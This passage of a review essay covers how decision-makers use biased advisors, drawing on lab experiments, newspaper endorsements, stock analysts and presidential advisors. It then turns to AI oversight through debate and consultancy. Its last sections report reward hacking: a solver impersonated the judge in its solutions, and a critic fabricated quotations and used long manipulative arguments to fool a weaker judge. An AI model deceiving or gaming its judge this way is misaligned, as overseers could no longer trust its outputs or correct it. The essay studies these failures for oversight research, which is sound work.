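| Always choose the advisor who opposes it | 17% | 43–48% |
| Choose the advisor likelier to give a certain answer | 13% | 19% |

Participants who always sought advice from an opponent did no better than those who always sought it from an ally. Each rule works for only one of the two kinds of bias, so a general preference for dissent did not remove the need to consider how the advisor might mislead.

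People who wanted certainty did worst, because they mistook a credible message for a useful one. When 70% of the balls are green and advisors can give false reports, an advisor biased towards orange says "green" only if the ball is green, and one biased towards green says "orange" only if it is orange. The first gives this certain answer 49% of the time, and the second only 21% of the time. But a participant who leans towards green would have guessed green anyway, so only the second advisor's certain answer changes her guess.

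For 158 participants, the experimenters then assigned the advisors instead of letting people choose. All four groups guessed much better with the more useful advisor, including the people who had been turning him down. Those who always chose an advisor who shared their leaning had achieved 41% of the possible improvement, and Charness and colleagues estimate that they would have achieved 77% if they had chosen the more useful advisors. They also interpreted the advice less accurately than the other groups, but most of their loss came from choosing the less useful advisor.

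The desire to protect a cherished belief can't explain these choices, because participants had no personal attachment to the colour of a ball and the mix in the urn kept changing. Many participants later described their rule and defended it as a good one. Participants with low scores on a reasoning test were more likely to use a bad rule. Charness and colleagues conclude that much of what looks like a preference for agreeable news is an error of reasoning. Such an error could affect even a mayor who sincerely wants to be right.

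People also seem to prefer like-minded sources when politics is involved. In *The Demand for News Accuracy*, Chopra, Haaland and Roth gave American respondents different information about whether a news outlet slanted its reports left, right or not at all, then measured demand for a newsletter of its articles. Learning of a slant reduced demand only among people whose politics it opposed. But the respondents were choosing something to read, and unlike the participants in the urn experiment, they may have wanted it for reasons other than making a correct decision.

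### Mistaking agreement for accuracy

Charness and colleagues told participants how reliable each advisor was. Usually a decision-maker has to judge reliability from what the advisors say, and she may do so by checking whether they agree with her. In *The Expert and the Charlatan*, Alysandratos, Boukouras and colleagues set up an experiment in which this check does not identify the reliable advisor.

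In one experiment, 272 students at two British universities answered eleven multiple-choice questions about economic policy. After each answer, they saw what two computerised advisors recommended. The Expert usually gave the answer that academic economists agreed on, with an accuracy of 85% in most sessions. The Charlatan gave whichever answer had been most popular among laypeople in an earlier pilot, and was right on six of the eleven questions. Participants didn't know which advisor was which. They then chose one to answer the whole questionnaire for them, and most were paid for each correct answer.

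In the first version, 69 participants knew how accurate the advisors were but not how the Charlatan picked his answers. Only 15% chose the Expert. The others were worse off for choosing the Charlatan, but their choice was not foolish. Someone who knows that one advisor is more accurate, but not which one, has reason to favour the advisor who agrees with her more often if she thinks her own answers are better than guesses.

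The other 203 participants learned how the Charlatan worked, with examples and a quiz to check that they understood, and this should have reversed the inference. A popular answer is by definition one that people like the participant tend to give. In the pilot, the most popular answer attracted 63% of people on average, so she should expect to agree with the Charlatan on about 63% of questions. If she answers 47% of questions correctly herself, she will agree with the Expert when both are right or when both make the same mistake. With four options per question, the probability of this is

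0.47 × 0.85 + 0.53 × 0.15/3 ≈ 0.43.

The advisor who agrees with her more is therefore probably the Charlatan, so she should choose the other. Still, only about 28% chose the Expert.

Overconfidence can't be the whole explanation. By this formula, a participant should trust the more agreeable advisor only if she expects to answer more than about 73% of the questions correctly. (Alysandratos and colleagues put the threshold at 60%, which doesn't follow from their own condition.) On average, participants thought they had answered just under six of the eleven questions correctly, or about 53%, which is below both thresholds. Those who chose the Charlatan were also slightly surer of their choice than those who chose the Expert.

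Participants then went through the questions again, learning the correct answer after each one and switching advisors whenever they liked. By the last question, only about half of them were using the Expert. Most of their choices fit a simple rule of counting each advisor's correct answers and giving extra credit to the one they had picked first. The amount of extra credit varied widely from person to person.

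This experiment gives a decision-maker a reason to prefer disagreement even when neither advisor has a stake in her decision. If she knows little about a subject on which popular opinion is often wrong, an advisor who keeps agreeing with her probably knows little too. This reasoning would not help a mayor who is well informed, and it would mislead one whose dissenting engineer was incompetent. Participants in the experiment, by contrast, knew that one of the two advisors was good.

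A second experiment, reported in *'Identify the Expert'* (Alysandratos, Boukouras and colleagues, 2023), made the problem much easier. The researchers preregistered their predictions and recruited members of the general public in England and Wales. There were now ten questions with two options each. The Expert was right on all ten, and the other advisor, now called the Populist, was right on four. Participants knew this, and they also knew how the Populist chose his answers.

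In one version, participants also learned how many questions they had answered correctly. The Expert was always right, so he must have agreed with them on exactly that many. Someone who scored four, and who agreed with one advisor on four questions and with the other on eight, could be certain that the first was the Expert without estimating any probabilities. This information improved choices a little, which suggests that overconfidence had played some part. Still, fewer than half of participants chose the Expert, a worse result than choosing at random would give.

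A final version tested whether pride was the obstacle. Participants again had to find the Expert, but next to the two advisors' recommendations they saw another person's answers and score instead of their own. They did no better, even though they had no answers of their own to defend.

Both experiments withheld the advisors' qualifications, reputations and explanations to isolate the effect of the advice itself. With only the advice to go on, most participants picked the advisor who agreed with them. A mayor choosing an engineer would therefore need to check his past projects, which she can usually do.

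## Evidence from politics, newspapers and finance

The effect of advice is harder to measure outside the laboratory, where no experimenter assigns the advisors or knows the right answer. A mayor picks her own engineer, often for reasons that also affect her decision, and once she has built route A, nobody learns how route B would have turned out. It is also hard to separate the effect of an unexpected recommendation from the effect of whatever prompted it. If a newspaper that usually supports one party endorses the other party's candidate, that candidate may be unusually good, and readers might have come to support him anyway.

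Studies of newspapers and stock markets handle these problems best, because they cover thousands of listeners and record when each piece of advice appeared. They test whether people allow for a speaker's known bias. Studies of political leaders are closer to the mayor's choice of an advisor but provide weaker evidence.

### Newspaper endorsements

Chiang and Knight (2011), in *Media Bias and Influence*, asked whether voters respond more to an endorsement that goes against a newspaper's usual politics. The figures here come from an earlier draft (Knight and Chiang, 2008). They used the National Annenberg Election Survey, which interviewed hundreds of American voters each day in the run-up to the 2000 and 2004 presidential elections and asked which newspaper they read most. They matched 32,014 respondents to 378 endorsements and their dates.

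People tend to read newspapers that share their politics, so readers of a newspaper that endorsed Al Gore in 2000 were likely to favour him already. Knight and Chiang therefore compared readers of the same newspaper interviewed before and after its endorsement. They also subtracted the daily changes common to all respondents to remove the effect of national news.

To measure how surprising an endorsement was, they estimated each newspaper's chance of endorsing the Democrat from its owner and from how its readers planned to vote beforehand. In their model, a newspaper gets imperfect information about which candidate is better and endorses the Democrat if that information is favourable enough to him. Let p be the newspaper's threshold, in standard deviations, so that a left-leaning newspaper has a low p. It endorses the Democrat with probability 1 − Φ(p), where Φ(p) is the share of a bell curve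 below p and φ(p) is the curve's height at p. A rational reader then moves towards the Democrat after a Democratic endorsement in proportion to

φ(p) / (1 − Φ(p)),

and towards the Republican after a Republican endorsement in proportion to

φ(p) / Φ(p).

A newspaper's endorsement should influence its readers more when the newspaper was less likely to make it. Knight and Chiang express this as a ratio, which they call the endorsement's credibility. They found that a one-unit increase in credibility raised support for the endorsed candidate by 2.9 percentage points (standard error 1.3).

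The table applies this estimate to five newspapers in 2000. The last column uses the same formula to show how far readers would have moved towards the other candidate if the newspaper had endorsed him instead.

| Newspaper | Readers supporting Gore beforehand | Estimated chance of endorsing Gore | Actual endorsement | Implied effect, in points | Effect of the opposite endorsement, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
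| New York Times | 75% | 90% | Gore | 0.5 | 5.1 |
| Dallas Morning News | 35% | 17% | Bush | 0.9 | 4.3 |
| Washington Post | 64% | 54% | Gore | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Chicago Sun-Times | 67% | 58% | Bush | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| Denver Post | 52% | 35% | Gore | 3.1 | 1.7 |

If readers correctly discount a newspaper's bias, that bias gives neither party an advantage on average. For example, the New York Times had a 90% chance of moving its readers slightly towards Gore and a 10% chance of moving them about nine times as far towards Bush, so the two effects cancel out.

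The model fixes the relative sizes of the effects in the table, such as the ratio between the New York Times and the Denver Post, and the survey data determine only their overall scale. Only 12% of respondents, about ten people per newspaper, were interviewed after the endorsement. The overall scale is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval for the Denver Post's effect of about 0.4 to 5.8 points.

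A better test is whether credibility matters at all. When Knight and Chiang assumed that every endorsement had the same effect, they estimated it at 1.1 points, indistinguishable from zero. When they also let the effect vary with credibility, the uniform part was again indistinguishable from zero, but each unit of credibility added 5.5 points, with a standard error of 2.6. If readers had taken endorsements at face value, the uniform effect would have been positive and credibility would have made no difference.

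The effect of credibility was larger among readers who called themselves moderates, at 5.1 points per unit. So partisan newspapers probably don't owe their small influence to readers who have already made up their minds.

Other checks are less reassuring. When Knight and Chiang estimated the two elections separately, a unit of credibility was worth 4.7 points in 2004 but only 1.5 in 2000, which was not statistically significant. Using the 2000 estimate would make the effects in the table about half as large. When they allowed each newspaper's readers to follow their own trend during the campaign, the combined estimate fell to 2.3 points and was significant only at the 10% level.

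Local events are another possible explanation. A candidate who visits Denver might win over both the newspaper and its readers, and subtracting national changes would not remove that effect. Knight and Chiang looked at 69 newspapers that published their endorsements on one of the last three Sundays before both elections. About 45% chose the same Sunday each time, which suggests that many endorsements followed a routine. They acknowledge that this doesn't rule out local events.

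The result supports the claim that a recommendation against a known bias carries more weight. It also shows a change in what people intended to do, not only in what they believed. But it doesn't show that voters should consult a newspaper that opposes them. Newspapers in the study mostly lean the same way as their readers, partly because Knight and Chiang inferred each newspaper's leaning from its readers. The Chicago Sun-Times endorsing Bush was like the pro-A engineer recommending route B, because both are like-minded advisors whose rare dissent can change a decision. The study also can't show whether the readers who switched chose the better candidate.

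### Stock analysts with conflicts of interest

Investors can see more clearly when they have trusted the wrong advice, because they lose money. *Are small investors naive about incentives?* (Malmendier and Shanthikumar, 2007) studies how investors respond to stock analysts' recommendations, which tend to be too favourable. The details here come from an earlier version (Malmendier and Shanthikumar, 2004).

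Analysts at brokerage firms rate shares from "strong buy" to "strong sell". Their employers earn commissions when clients trade, and a "buy" can interest any client, while a "sell" mostly interests those who already own the share. Company managers may also stop talking to analysts who criticise them. The pressure to give favourable ratings is greater on affiliated analysts, whose employer also helps the rated company issue shares or other securities and wants to keep its business. Only 4.5% of the recommendations in the data were negative.

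An investor who understands this should read each rating as less favourable than it sounds. She should treat "hold" as a reason to sell, "buy" as a reason to do nothing, and only "strong buy" as a reason to buy. She should also discount ratings from affiliated analysts more heavily than ratings from other analysts.

Malmendier and Shanthikumar compared large and small trades on the New York Stock Exchange from 1993 to 2002, assuming that large trades come mainly from institutions and small ones from individuals.

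| Recommendation | Large traders | Small traders |
|---|---|---|
| Strong buy | Bought if the analyst was unaffiliated | Bought |
| Buy | No unusual trading | Bought |
| Hold | Sold | No unusual trading |
| Difference between affiliated and unaffiliated analysts | Discounted affiliated analysts more | None |

Large traders behaved much as the theory recommends, while small traders took analysts' ratings literally, which led to losses. A portfolio based on affiliated analysts' advice did worse than one based on unaffiliated analysts' advice over every period from three months to five years.

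Small investors may not have known which analysts had a conflict of interest, since finding out takes time, but Malmendier and Shanthikumar argue that this can't be the whole explanation. Investors who couldn't identify the affiliated analysts could still have discounted all analysts' recommendations by the average amount, and so sold after a "hold". Or they could have relied on analysts at firms that never do this kind of business with companies. Those analysts gave the least biased recommendations, but small investors showed no unusual response to them.

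Large traders may have sold after a "hold" for other reasons, such as their own research, and the trading records don't show how they interpreted the advice. Still, they responded differently to affiliated and unaffiliated analysts, as one would expect if they knew about the conflict of interest.

Competition among analysts did not protect small investors. Affiliated analysts exaggerated more when more analysts covered a share. This is consistent with the models of opposed advisors, which require competitors to have different biases, because nearly all of these analysts had reason to be too optimistic.

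The newspaper readers seem to have allowed for bias better than the small investors did, perhaps because regular readers know a newspaper's politics, whereas an investor has to learn that "hold" is bad news. Before hiring a biased advisor, a decision-maker should therefore ask whether she will interpret his advice correctly. If the mayor had simply followed the anti-A engineer's advice, she would have done worse than with no advice.

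### Presidents and their advisors

Foreign policy is closer to the case of the mayor and her engineer, because a leader hears from people she knows and then decides. In *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making*, Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2023) collected records of 2,685 meetings between American presidents and their advisors from 1947 to 1988. They asked whether hawks, who are more willing to use force, give different advice from doves, and whether presidents act on that advice.

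Jost and colleagues estimated advisors' hawkishness from biographical facts, such as party, military service and education. They couldn't measure it by what the advisors recommended, because they were trying to explain those recommendations. They used Cold War surveys of the foreign-policy elite to work out how the biographical facts related to hawkish answers, then applied the pattern to 1,134 people who spoke at the meetings.

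In a sample of the records, presidents asked for information or opinions in about a third of their contributions, and 64% of meetings included some disagreement. In another sample, advisors at the 80th percentile of hawkishness were 72% more likely to recommend conflict than those at the 20th. Some advisors might have gained influence by arguing against their usual position, but on average they did not.

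Presidents were also more likely to choose conflict when hawks dominated the discussion, even after allowing for the president's own hawkishness. This could happen even if presidents properly discounted hawkish advice. A mayor who interprets every message correctly still chooses route A more often if she asks the pro-A engineer than if she asks the neutral one.

Selection is a more serious difficulty. A president who already expects to use force may invite more hawks, so the decision may determine who attends the meeting. Lyndon Johnson, for example, excluded his vice-president, Hubert Humphrey, from discussions of Vietnam in 1965 after Humphrey opposed escalation. Jost and colleagues considered several such possibilities and found that the advisors' views did not simply mirror the president's. But they could not assign advisors to presidents at random, and biographical facts measure opinions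 only roughly.

If advisors rarely argue against type, the unexpected warnings Myers studies must be rare too. She thinks these warnings matter most to leaders who expect to be held accountable for foreign-policy mistakes, and she bases this on three historical decisions.

Three examples can show that such a warning is possible, and perhaps how a leader used it, but not how often biased advisors give useful warnings. A case would count against Myers's argument if a leader ignored an unexpected warning, followed one that turned out to be wrong, or found the same warning just as persuasive from a neutral advisor. A fair test would have to include decisions chosen without knowing which of these had happened.

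### Why leaders appoint people who disagree with them

A leader who appoints an opponent may want something other than better information. Malis (2024), in *Foreign Policy Appointments*, examined defence and foreign ministers in 58 countries from 1963 to 2021. Leaders from dovish parties were more than twice as likely as leaders from hawkish parties to choose a minister from another party or no party. Both groups made fewer such appointments as they approached re-election.

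Malis explains the pattern with a model in which a minister affects foreign governments and voters as well as the leader. A hawkish minister can deter an attack, because a foreign government expects the leader to follow the minister's advice in a crisis. A minister who owes the leader little can also criticise a bad decision in public. The threat of such criticism makes a dovish leader more willing to fight if he would otherwise be too reluctant, which also helps deter an attack. The same threat makes a hawkish leader less willing to fight, so he gains no deterrence from an independent minister.

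In the model, an appointment that improves deterrence, the accuracy of advice or the leader's popularity always makes one of the other two worse. A dovish leader may therefore appoint a hawk to improve deterrence even if the hawk's advice is less accurate, so his choice of minister is poor evidence that disagreement improves advice.

Barack Obama's decision to keep Robert Gates as defence secretary has at least two possible explanations. Migrow and colleagues used it as an example of a leader who keeps a well-informed advisor with different views. Malis cites Gates's memoir, in which Gates wrote that his staying would show foreigners that American resolve had not weakened. Both reasons could be true, and the appointment alone does not show which mattered more.

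Malis describes the evidence from the 58 countries as consistent with the model, not as proof of it. Dovish and hawkish parties may differ in other ways that affect appointments. For example, a dovish party may have fewer politicians with defence experience.

A leader may also have reason to give a dissenting advisor influence because the advisor can affect public opinion. Saunders (2018), in *Leaders, Advisers, and the Political Origins of Elite Support for War*, argues that advisors' statements can turn the public for or against a war, so a leader may make concessions to an advisor to influence what he says in public. She supports the argument with a survey experiment and a case study. On this account, an advisor can change a decision without changing the leader's beliefs.

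Saunders extends the argument in her 2024 book, *The Insiders' Game*. According to New Books Network's summary, she contends that presidential advisors, legislators and military officials constrain decisions about war more than voters do. The Cato Institute reports that she concludes bargaining with these insiders tends to make wartime policy more hawkish. A president who has to bargain with advisors can't choose them only for the quality of their information.

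There is better evidence that audiences draw conclusions when someone acts against type, as the models of third-party persuasion assume. Malis cites an experiment by Trager and Vavreck in which independent voters harshly penalised Democratic presidents for staying out of a conflict but rewarded Republican presidents for it. In a similar experiment by Mattes and Weeks, people mostly saw a hawk who sought conciliation as a moderate, but saw a dove who did so as an extreme pacifist. These experiments controlled what participants read, so an unusually good policy can't explain the difference. However, they measured how people judged the leaders, not whether the leaders had made the right decision.

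### Whether disagreement improves decisions

None of these studies links disagreement among advisors to better decisions. Jost and colleagues recorded how often presidents and advisors disagreed, and whether the president chose conflict, but did not judge whether that choice was wise. They cite earlier research connecting some ways of organising advice with more accurate assessments and more effective policies, but that research concerns a group's procedures, which may work well or badly whether or not its members disagree.

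The closest evidence on effort comes from the US Supreme Court. Che and Kartik suggest that when the justices disagree, the lower courts and the public who read their opinions are probably divided too. The justices then have more people to persuade and more reason to work on their arguments. Che and Kartik report that in "a simple regression analysis" the Court's majority opinions tended to be longer when more justices dissented.

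They published no further details of the regression, so readers can't judge the size of the effect or whether the analysis accounts for the difficulty of the case. Difficult cases may both divide the justices and need longer opinions. The majority may also write more to answer the dissenters' arguments, even if it does no extra research. Even if disagreement did cause the extra length, the result would be weak evidence of better decisions, because a long opinion may be no better reasoned than a short one.

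Che and Kartik also give a historical example, the English case of *Davies v. Mann*. Under an earlier rule, people could not recover damages if their own negligence had contributed to an accident. The court wanted to rule for a negligent plaintiff, so it developed a doctrine that still held a defendant liable if he had the last clear chance to avoid the harm. Che and Kartik see this as the work of judges who had to persuade others to accept an unusual ruling. The example fits their model, but the need to persuade can equally well explain why a court produces an elaborate argument for a bad ruling.

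## AI advisors whose aims may differ from the overseer's

The mayor could ask an AI system instead of an engineer about the tram. AI researchers would call her the overseer, because she has to check the system's work as well as use it, though the system may know more than she does. Developers train such systems by rewarding some outputs over others, and the rewards may not match her interests. For example, a company might reward an advice system for keeping people on its website.

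Models of human advisors apply to AI systems only under certain conditions. A surprising recommendation is strong evidence only if the overseer knows which way the advisor leans. A contrarian's evidence helps her most if she can check it. Disagreement leads to more research only if it affects how much effort the advisor makes. A second advisor can correct the first only if they don't make the same mistakes.

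### Assigned biases and unknown aims

An overseer can deliberately bias an AI system by telling it that it scores higher when she chooses route A. She then knows which route it favors. Training can also leave a system with aims that nobody intended or has identified.

The difference matters for a surprising recommendation. Suppose an AI system reads the four-grade survey, and the mayor gives A a probability of 0.65. If she knows that the system leans towards A as the pro-A engineer does, a recommendation of B lowers her belief in A to 0.32, and she switches routes. Now suppose the system is equally likely to follow the pro-A engineer's rule or the anti-A engineer's, and she can't tell which. It then recommends B 35% of the time when A is better and 65% of the time when B is better. After a recommendation of B, her belief in A is

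(0.65 × 0.35) / (0.65 × 0.35 + 0.35 × 0.65) = 0.5.

The overseer is exactly undecided, so the advice doesn't improve her chance of choosing correctly. A system with unknown aims might also recommend B just to seem unbiased, as some of Morris's advisors did.

Researchers sometimes assign a system a position to defend. A system that must argue for A will do so whatever the survey shows, so the mayor learns nothing from the fact that it recommends A. She can learn from its arguments, but only if she can check them.

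### Language models with a stated bias

Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, turned Crawford and Sobel's model of decisions about quantities into a test of honesty for language models. They gave each model a number between 0 and 1 and asked it to send one message to a receiver, who wanted to choose that number. They told the model that its payoff was highest if the receiver chose a number b higher than the true one. The test covered eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and produced 39,569 messages.

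The benchmark was the most informative equilibrium, in which the advisor reveals only which interval contains the number. Hasani Balyani and colleagues divided the range into 20 equal bins and scored each message by the share of uncertainty about the correct bin it removed, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The last two columns of the table show the losses for the same biases, calculated with the formulas for Crawford and Sobel's model.

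| Bias, b | Intervals in the best equilibrium | Information in the best equilibrium | Information in the models' messages | Receiver's loss in the best equilibrium | Receiver's loss if she believes a report of the number plus b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.003 | 0.0001 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 | 0.013 | 0.002 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 | 0.026 | 0.006 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.035 | 0.014 |

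The models' messages became less informative as the bias grew, as the theory predicts, but they always conveyed far more than the equilibrium allows. The results were almost the same whether the instructions stressed honesty or told the model to maximise its payoff. The averages exclude Llama-3.3-70B, which often ignored the required format.

In most cases, the models stated the true number plus the bias. When b was 0.01, 99.5% of their reports were within 0.002 of that sum. An advisor who expects the listener to believe him exaggerates in exactly this way. People in the laboratory experiments also revealed more than theory predicts. An overseer who knows the bias can subtract it and recover the truth. Even an overseer who believes every report does better than she would in the best equilibrium. But if she has the direction of the bias wrong, her correction doubles the error, which at b =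 0.12 would make her loss about 0.058.

The models' openness may not reflect a commitment to honesty. The receiver was a statistical program that learned from the messages how to correct for the exaggeration, so vagueness would only have increased the sender's loss. When Hasani Balyani and colleagues told the models how many intervals the equilibrium had, the four reasoning models named a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, and the other four almost never did. Using intervals usually lowered the model's payoff.

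Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show what these models would do if being vague were to their advantage. The test also covered only biases assigned in the instructions. A system that had acquired a bias in training might not add it to the truth as neatly as these models did.

### An advisor that learns from its rewards

The language models in this test did not practise the game. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) studies an advisor that learns from experience which messages work. The advisor, a simple algorithm called a Q-learner, keeps a table of estimated payoffs for every combination of true number and message. After each round, it moves the estimate for the combination it just used towards the payoff it received. It usually sends the message with the highest estimate for the true number, but sometimes sends one at random.

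The decision-maker in the model knows which numbers currently lead the algorithm to send each message. When she receives a message, she chooses the average of the numbers that lead to it. She doesn't try to train the algorithm by punishing exaggeration, because she is one of many users.

If the algorithm and the decision-maker have the same preferences, the algorithm learns to communicate even if its messages mean nothing at first. Calvano and colleagues prove that, with 21 possible numbers, any stable outcome gives the decision-maker at least 98% of the benefit of full information.

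Calvano and colleagues prove that if the algorithm's bias is more than half the gap between neighbouring numbers, no equilibrium in this version of Crawford and Sobel's model can be a stable outcome, so the algorithm's behaviour never settles. They also simulate how it behaves with biases of 0.1 and 0.2.

Suppose the bias is 0.1 and the true number is 0.3. The algorithm gets its best payoff from a message that the decision-maker reads as 0.4, so it learns to send that one. She notices the change and starts to read the message as something between 0.3 and 0.4. When the true number is 0.4, that reading is now too low for the algorithm, so it learns to send a higher message. The same thing happens for higher numbers.

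Meanwhile, the message for the lowest number becomes rare. When it does appear, the algorithm has probably sent it at random, so the decision-maker treats it as uninformative and chooses about 0.5. This makes the message attractive when the true number is near the middle, so the algorithm begins to use it there, and the cycle continues. Calvano and colleagues liken the pattern to an escalator. At the top of the range, where little room is left to exaggerate, the algorithm sends the same message for a whole group of numbers.

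Below that group, the algorithm sends a nearly separate message for each number at any given moment. The decision-maker therefore learns more than she would in the best equilibrium, and both sides got higher average payoffs in the simulations. The algorithm keeps exaggerating, but she adjusts her interpretation faster than it learns.

This result depends on the overseer keeping up with changes in what the algorithm's messages mean. If she relied on last month's meanings, she would choose numbers that were too high. Calvano and colleagues conjecture that if the decision-maker learned more slowly than the algorithm, communication would become less informative and might collapse. Their algorithm is also far simpler than a language model, and they have not yet tested whether people can follow a language that keeps changing.

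A designer who doesn't know whether the algorithm is biased also doesn't know how quickly it should reduce its random experiments, because no single rate is best for both cases. If the rate is very slow, the algorithm nearly always learns to reveal everything when preferences are aligned, but its own payoff is lower in the simulations when they are not.

### Debate and consultancy

So far, the overseer has listened to one advisor and had to interpret its messages correctly. In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate, in which she listens to two AI systems. As *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes it, the systems argue opposite sides of a question, a human judge picks the winner, and the winner receives a reward. The reward gives each system an incentive to expose the other's errors, which makes the judge's task easier.

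*Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy* emphasises that debate was originally proposed as a training method. The judge may be unable to assess a whole answer, but the debate may narrow the dispute to a small claim that she can check. If true positions are easier to defend than false ones, rewarding the winner should gradually make the systems more honest. But the reward is for persuading the judge, so it could also teach them to exploit her weaknesses.

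Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and may respond to the judge's questions. In the original version, they assign it the wrong answer half the time. This is a hard test for the judge, because she can't learn anything from which answer the consultant defends.

In 2024, Khan and colleagues ran debates about passages of text that only the debaters could read. Kenton led a study that year that included mathematics, coding and logic problems, where the judge could see everything the debaters saw. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), judges in both studies were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. *Confirmation bias* (2025) adds that Khan and colleagues' judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, so they became less accurate as the consultants improved.

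The advantage of debate was smaller in Kenton's study. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests that some of the earlier gains came from debaters quoting the hidden passage rather than from better checking. That would fit Milgrom and Roberts's model, in which opposed parties have the same evidence.

### Human judges

Recent experiments with people are fairly encouraging. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged whether claims about COVID-19 were true. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy.

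*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with a total of 507 people on little-known scientific and technological subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half of the participants started with a false general belief about their subject. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read a discussion, and chose again. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 took three turns each, with at most 100 words per turn.

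Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy. The gain from debate is less impressive than it looks because the debate group began below 50% and would have improved even if the debate had only made people forget their beliefs and guess. The group finished about eight percentage points above chance. The percentages also imply only about 90 people in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group, too few to show that the difference between the two final figures is more than luck.

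When Carro and colleagues grouped the judges and weighted each person's vote by their confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate before deciding made almost no difference.

### AI judges

A model produces too many answers during training for people to judge, so developers often want a weaker AI model to judge them instead. Carro and colleagues found that this substitution is risky. Their AI judges also chose between the two statements before and after reading the discussion.

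| Judge | Arrangement | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Statistically significant change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Debate | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consultancy | 84.4% | 76.6% | Yes |
| Gemma-3-4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

In another version, Carro and colleagues gave some judges a true general belief about the subject and others a false one. Debate tended to strengthen the belief Claude Sonnet 4 started with. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with a true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with a false one. One side of every debate argues for what the judge already believes, so a judge that favours the side it agrees with can become more confident in its mistake. Consultancy had the opposite effect on this judge, lowering its accuracy with a true belief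 and raising it with a false one. Unlike Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro became more accurate after debate when it started with a false belief, improving from 3.5% to 20.2%.

Elasky and colleagues studied what makes debate useful to an AI judge. In their version, a strong model proposes a solution to a problem, a critic (another copy of the same model) says whether it agrees, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. They compared this with consultancy, in which the strong model defends its own solution without a critic. They never force a model to defend an answer it considers wrong, so consultancy is a fairer comparison than it would be otherwise.

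Critics helped in three of the five pairs of models that Elasky and colleagues first tested. The follow-up, *When does debate help a weak judge?* by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, reports accuracy gains over consultancy of about 11 percentage points in two pairs working on logic puzzles and 7.6 points in one pair writing code. Most of the improvement came from judges rejecting wrong solutions they would otherwise have accepted.

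In all three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the best coding pair, the judge did some of its own checking in 98% of the correct verdicts that Elasky and colleagues examined. In one of the unsuccessful pairs, this figure fell from 82% with consultancy to 31% with a critic, because the judge mostly summarised the critic's opinion. The evidence was equally checkable in both pairs, so an overseer also needs to make sure that the judge checks it.

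Even the strongest Qwen judge relied heavily on the critic. It reached the right verdict 88% of the time when the critic was right, but only 47% of the time when the critic was wrong. Elasky and colleagues caution that critics tend to be wrong on harder problems, which would explain part of the difference.

The follow-up added mathematics, where debate beat consultancy in two of three pairs, by 2.5 and 5.0 points. In the pair with the larger gain, a judge who saw only the solution did as well as one who saw the debate, so the critic apparently helped there mainly by undoing the harm done by a persuasive consultant.

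A reader of the follow-up objected that the experiment is not really debate, because the critic has no reason to oppose the proposer. It is therefore weak evidence for appointing an opponent, but it does show that a judge can benefit from a second opinion from a more capable model with no assigned side. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first comment.

### Training with an opponent

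Two experiments come closer to the original proposal by using debate to train models. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model from Google's Gemini family to solve hard mathematics problems. A weaker model judged each solution by voting eight times on whether it was correct, and the solver's reward was the share of "correct" votes. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure the results.

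When the solver trained alone, it soon learned to persuade the judge instead of solving the problems. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, a failure called reward hacking. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained passages impersonating the judge or a critic.

In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which read the solution and argued against it. If the solver received a share r of the votes, the critic's reward was 1 − r. The judge then stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the solver trained alone and 77.3% for one trained on the right answers. The peak was only slightly higher than for the solver trained alone, but accuracy then stayed high instead of falling. This matters because a developer who doesn't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

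The critic's reward resembles the pay of Dewatripont and Tirole's advocates, who earn a bonus only if the decision goes their way. Kenton and colleagues report that in early trials, critics not trained alongside the solver did no better than no critic, which suggests that the reward for successful opposition mattered. This result doesn't test Che and Kartik's persuasion motive, because the solver and critic were the same model and had no difference of opinion with the judge. A developer can also increase an AI system's effort directly by giving it more computing time, so she has less need to use disagreement to motivate it.

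The reward also changed what the overseer could infer from the critic's comments. Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was correct, which is good evidence when it comes from a critic with this reward. By the end it rarely conceded, even when it was instructed to confirm correct solutions. Once the critic attacks almost everything, the overseer can infer very little from the fact that it attacked, and only the content of the attack can help.

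### A persuasive critic can mislead the judge

A critic rewarded for persuading a weak judge can deceive that judge, just as a consultant can. When Kenton and colleagues let the critic write as much as it liked, it won almost every debate with long arguments that impressed the judge. They had to limit the critic to 150 words, which also left it less room to explain real errors. They think this kind of manipulation is likely unless developers restrict the debaters.

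With a weaker judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them even though it could have checked them against the solution. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable. An AI advisor's evidence therefore counts as verifiable only if the judge would notice that it was fabricated.

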